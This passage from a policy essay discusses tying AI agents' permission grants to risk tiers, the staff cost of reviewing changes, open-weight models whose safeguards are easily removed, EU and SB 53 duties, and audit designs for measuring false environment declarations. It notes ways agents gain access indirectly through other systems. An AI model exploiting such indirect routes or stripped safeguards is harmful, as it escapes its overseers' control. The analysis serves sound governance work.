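An audit describes the environment on the day of the visit. To keep the tier up to date between visits, a company can link the tier to the system that issues permissions. The system stores the agent's tier and the access that the tier allows. When someone requests email access for the help-desk agent, the system checks whether the access would move the agent into a higher tier. If so, it withholds the access until the company has met the higher tier's requirements.

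This reverses the usual order, in which an employee grants access and someone is supposed to update the paperwork later. It also makes a favourable declaration less useful, because the agent can't get more access than the company declared.

Reviewing every change would take a lot of staff time. A company with 200 agents, each with two permission changes a month, would face 400 reviews a month. At half a day each, those reviews would take 200 days of work, or about ten full-time employees. If only 5% of the changes crossed a tier boundary and the company reviewed only those, the work would take ten days a month. Reviewers would also be less likely to stop paying attention the way Claude Code's users did.

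Several changes within one tier can add up, so the system has to check the agent's total access with each change. It may also miss changes that don't involve the agent's own permissions. For example, someone might save salary records in a folder the agent can already read, or connect the agent to another one that can send email. A company would still need to review regularly what the agent can do, directly or through other systems.

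### Models that anyone can download

None of this helps a developer that publishes its model's weights, because the developer doesn't set or see the environments in which people run the model. Someone who downloads the model to commit a crime won't declare an environment.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that downloadable models are three to twelve months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. They also note that people can remove these models' safeguards fairly easily. The developer of such a model therefore has to assume that someone will run it without safeguards or isolation.

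Its duties should depend on what the model could do in those conditions. Bengio and colleagues recommend testing for the worst misuse before release, including by deliberately retraining the model to do harm. They say that carefully filtering the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards.

The law partly follows this approach. The EU exempts developers of openly licensed models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Under SB 53, releasing a model's weights counts as deploying it, because others can then copy and modify it. A developer covered by the law therefore has to publish a transparency report when it releases weights.

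A developer can't withdraw a model from the few people who download it and do something dangerous with it, so it can reduce the danger only before release. The burden on developers may still seem unfair, since most people who download a model will do nothing dangerous with it, but a threshold based on capability would exempt developers of weak models.

The operator can have separate duties based on its own environment. If a bank downloads a powerful model and runs it in a well-built container, the container could reduce the bank's duties. It should not reduce the developer's duties, because the developer has released the same weights to everyone else.

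### What would settle the dispute

Evidence is missing on how often declarations are wrong, and why. Regulators or independent auditors could inspect a random sample of declared environments and publish the error rate. If they found no errors in 300 inspections, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was no more than about 1%, by the rule of three (3/n).

They could also compare companies that get lighter requirements for a controlled environment with similar companies that don't. If 12% of declarations were wrong in the first group and 4% in the second, the incentive would be a likely cause. If the rate was 12% in both, ordinary mistakes and drift would be a better explanation.

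For each wrong declaration, the auditors should record how long it had been out of date. Companies that link permissions to tiers should have much shorter delays than those that update declarations by hand. If they don't, too many important changes are happening outside the permission system.

Low error rates and short delays would support letting a declared environment lower an agent's tier. If errors were common but unrelated to whether a company benefited from its declaration, a rule-maker could require automatic checks before lowering the tier. If companies that benefited from their declarations made many more errors than others, the rule-maker should not lower a tier for isolation until an auditor had confirmed it.
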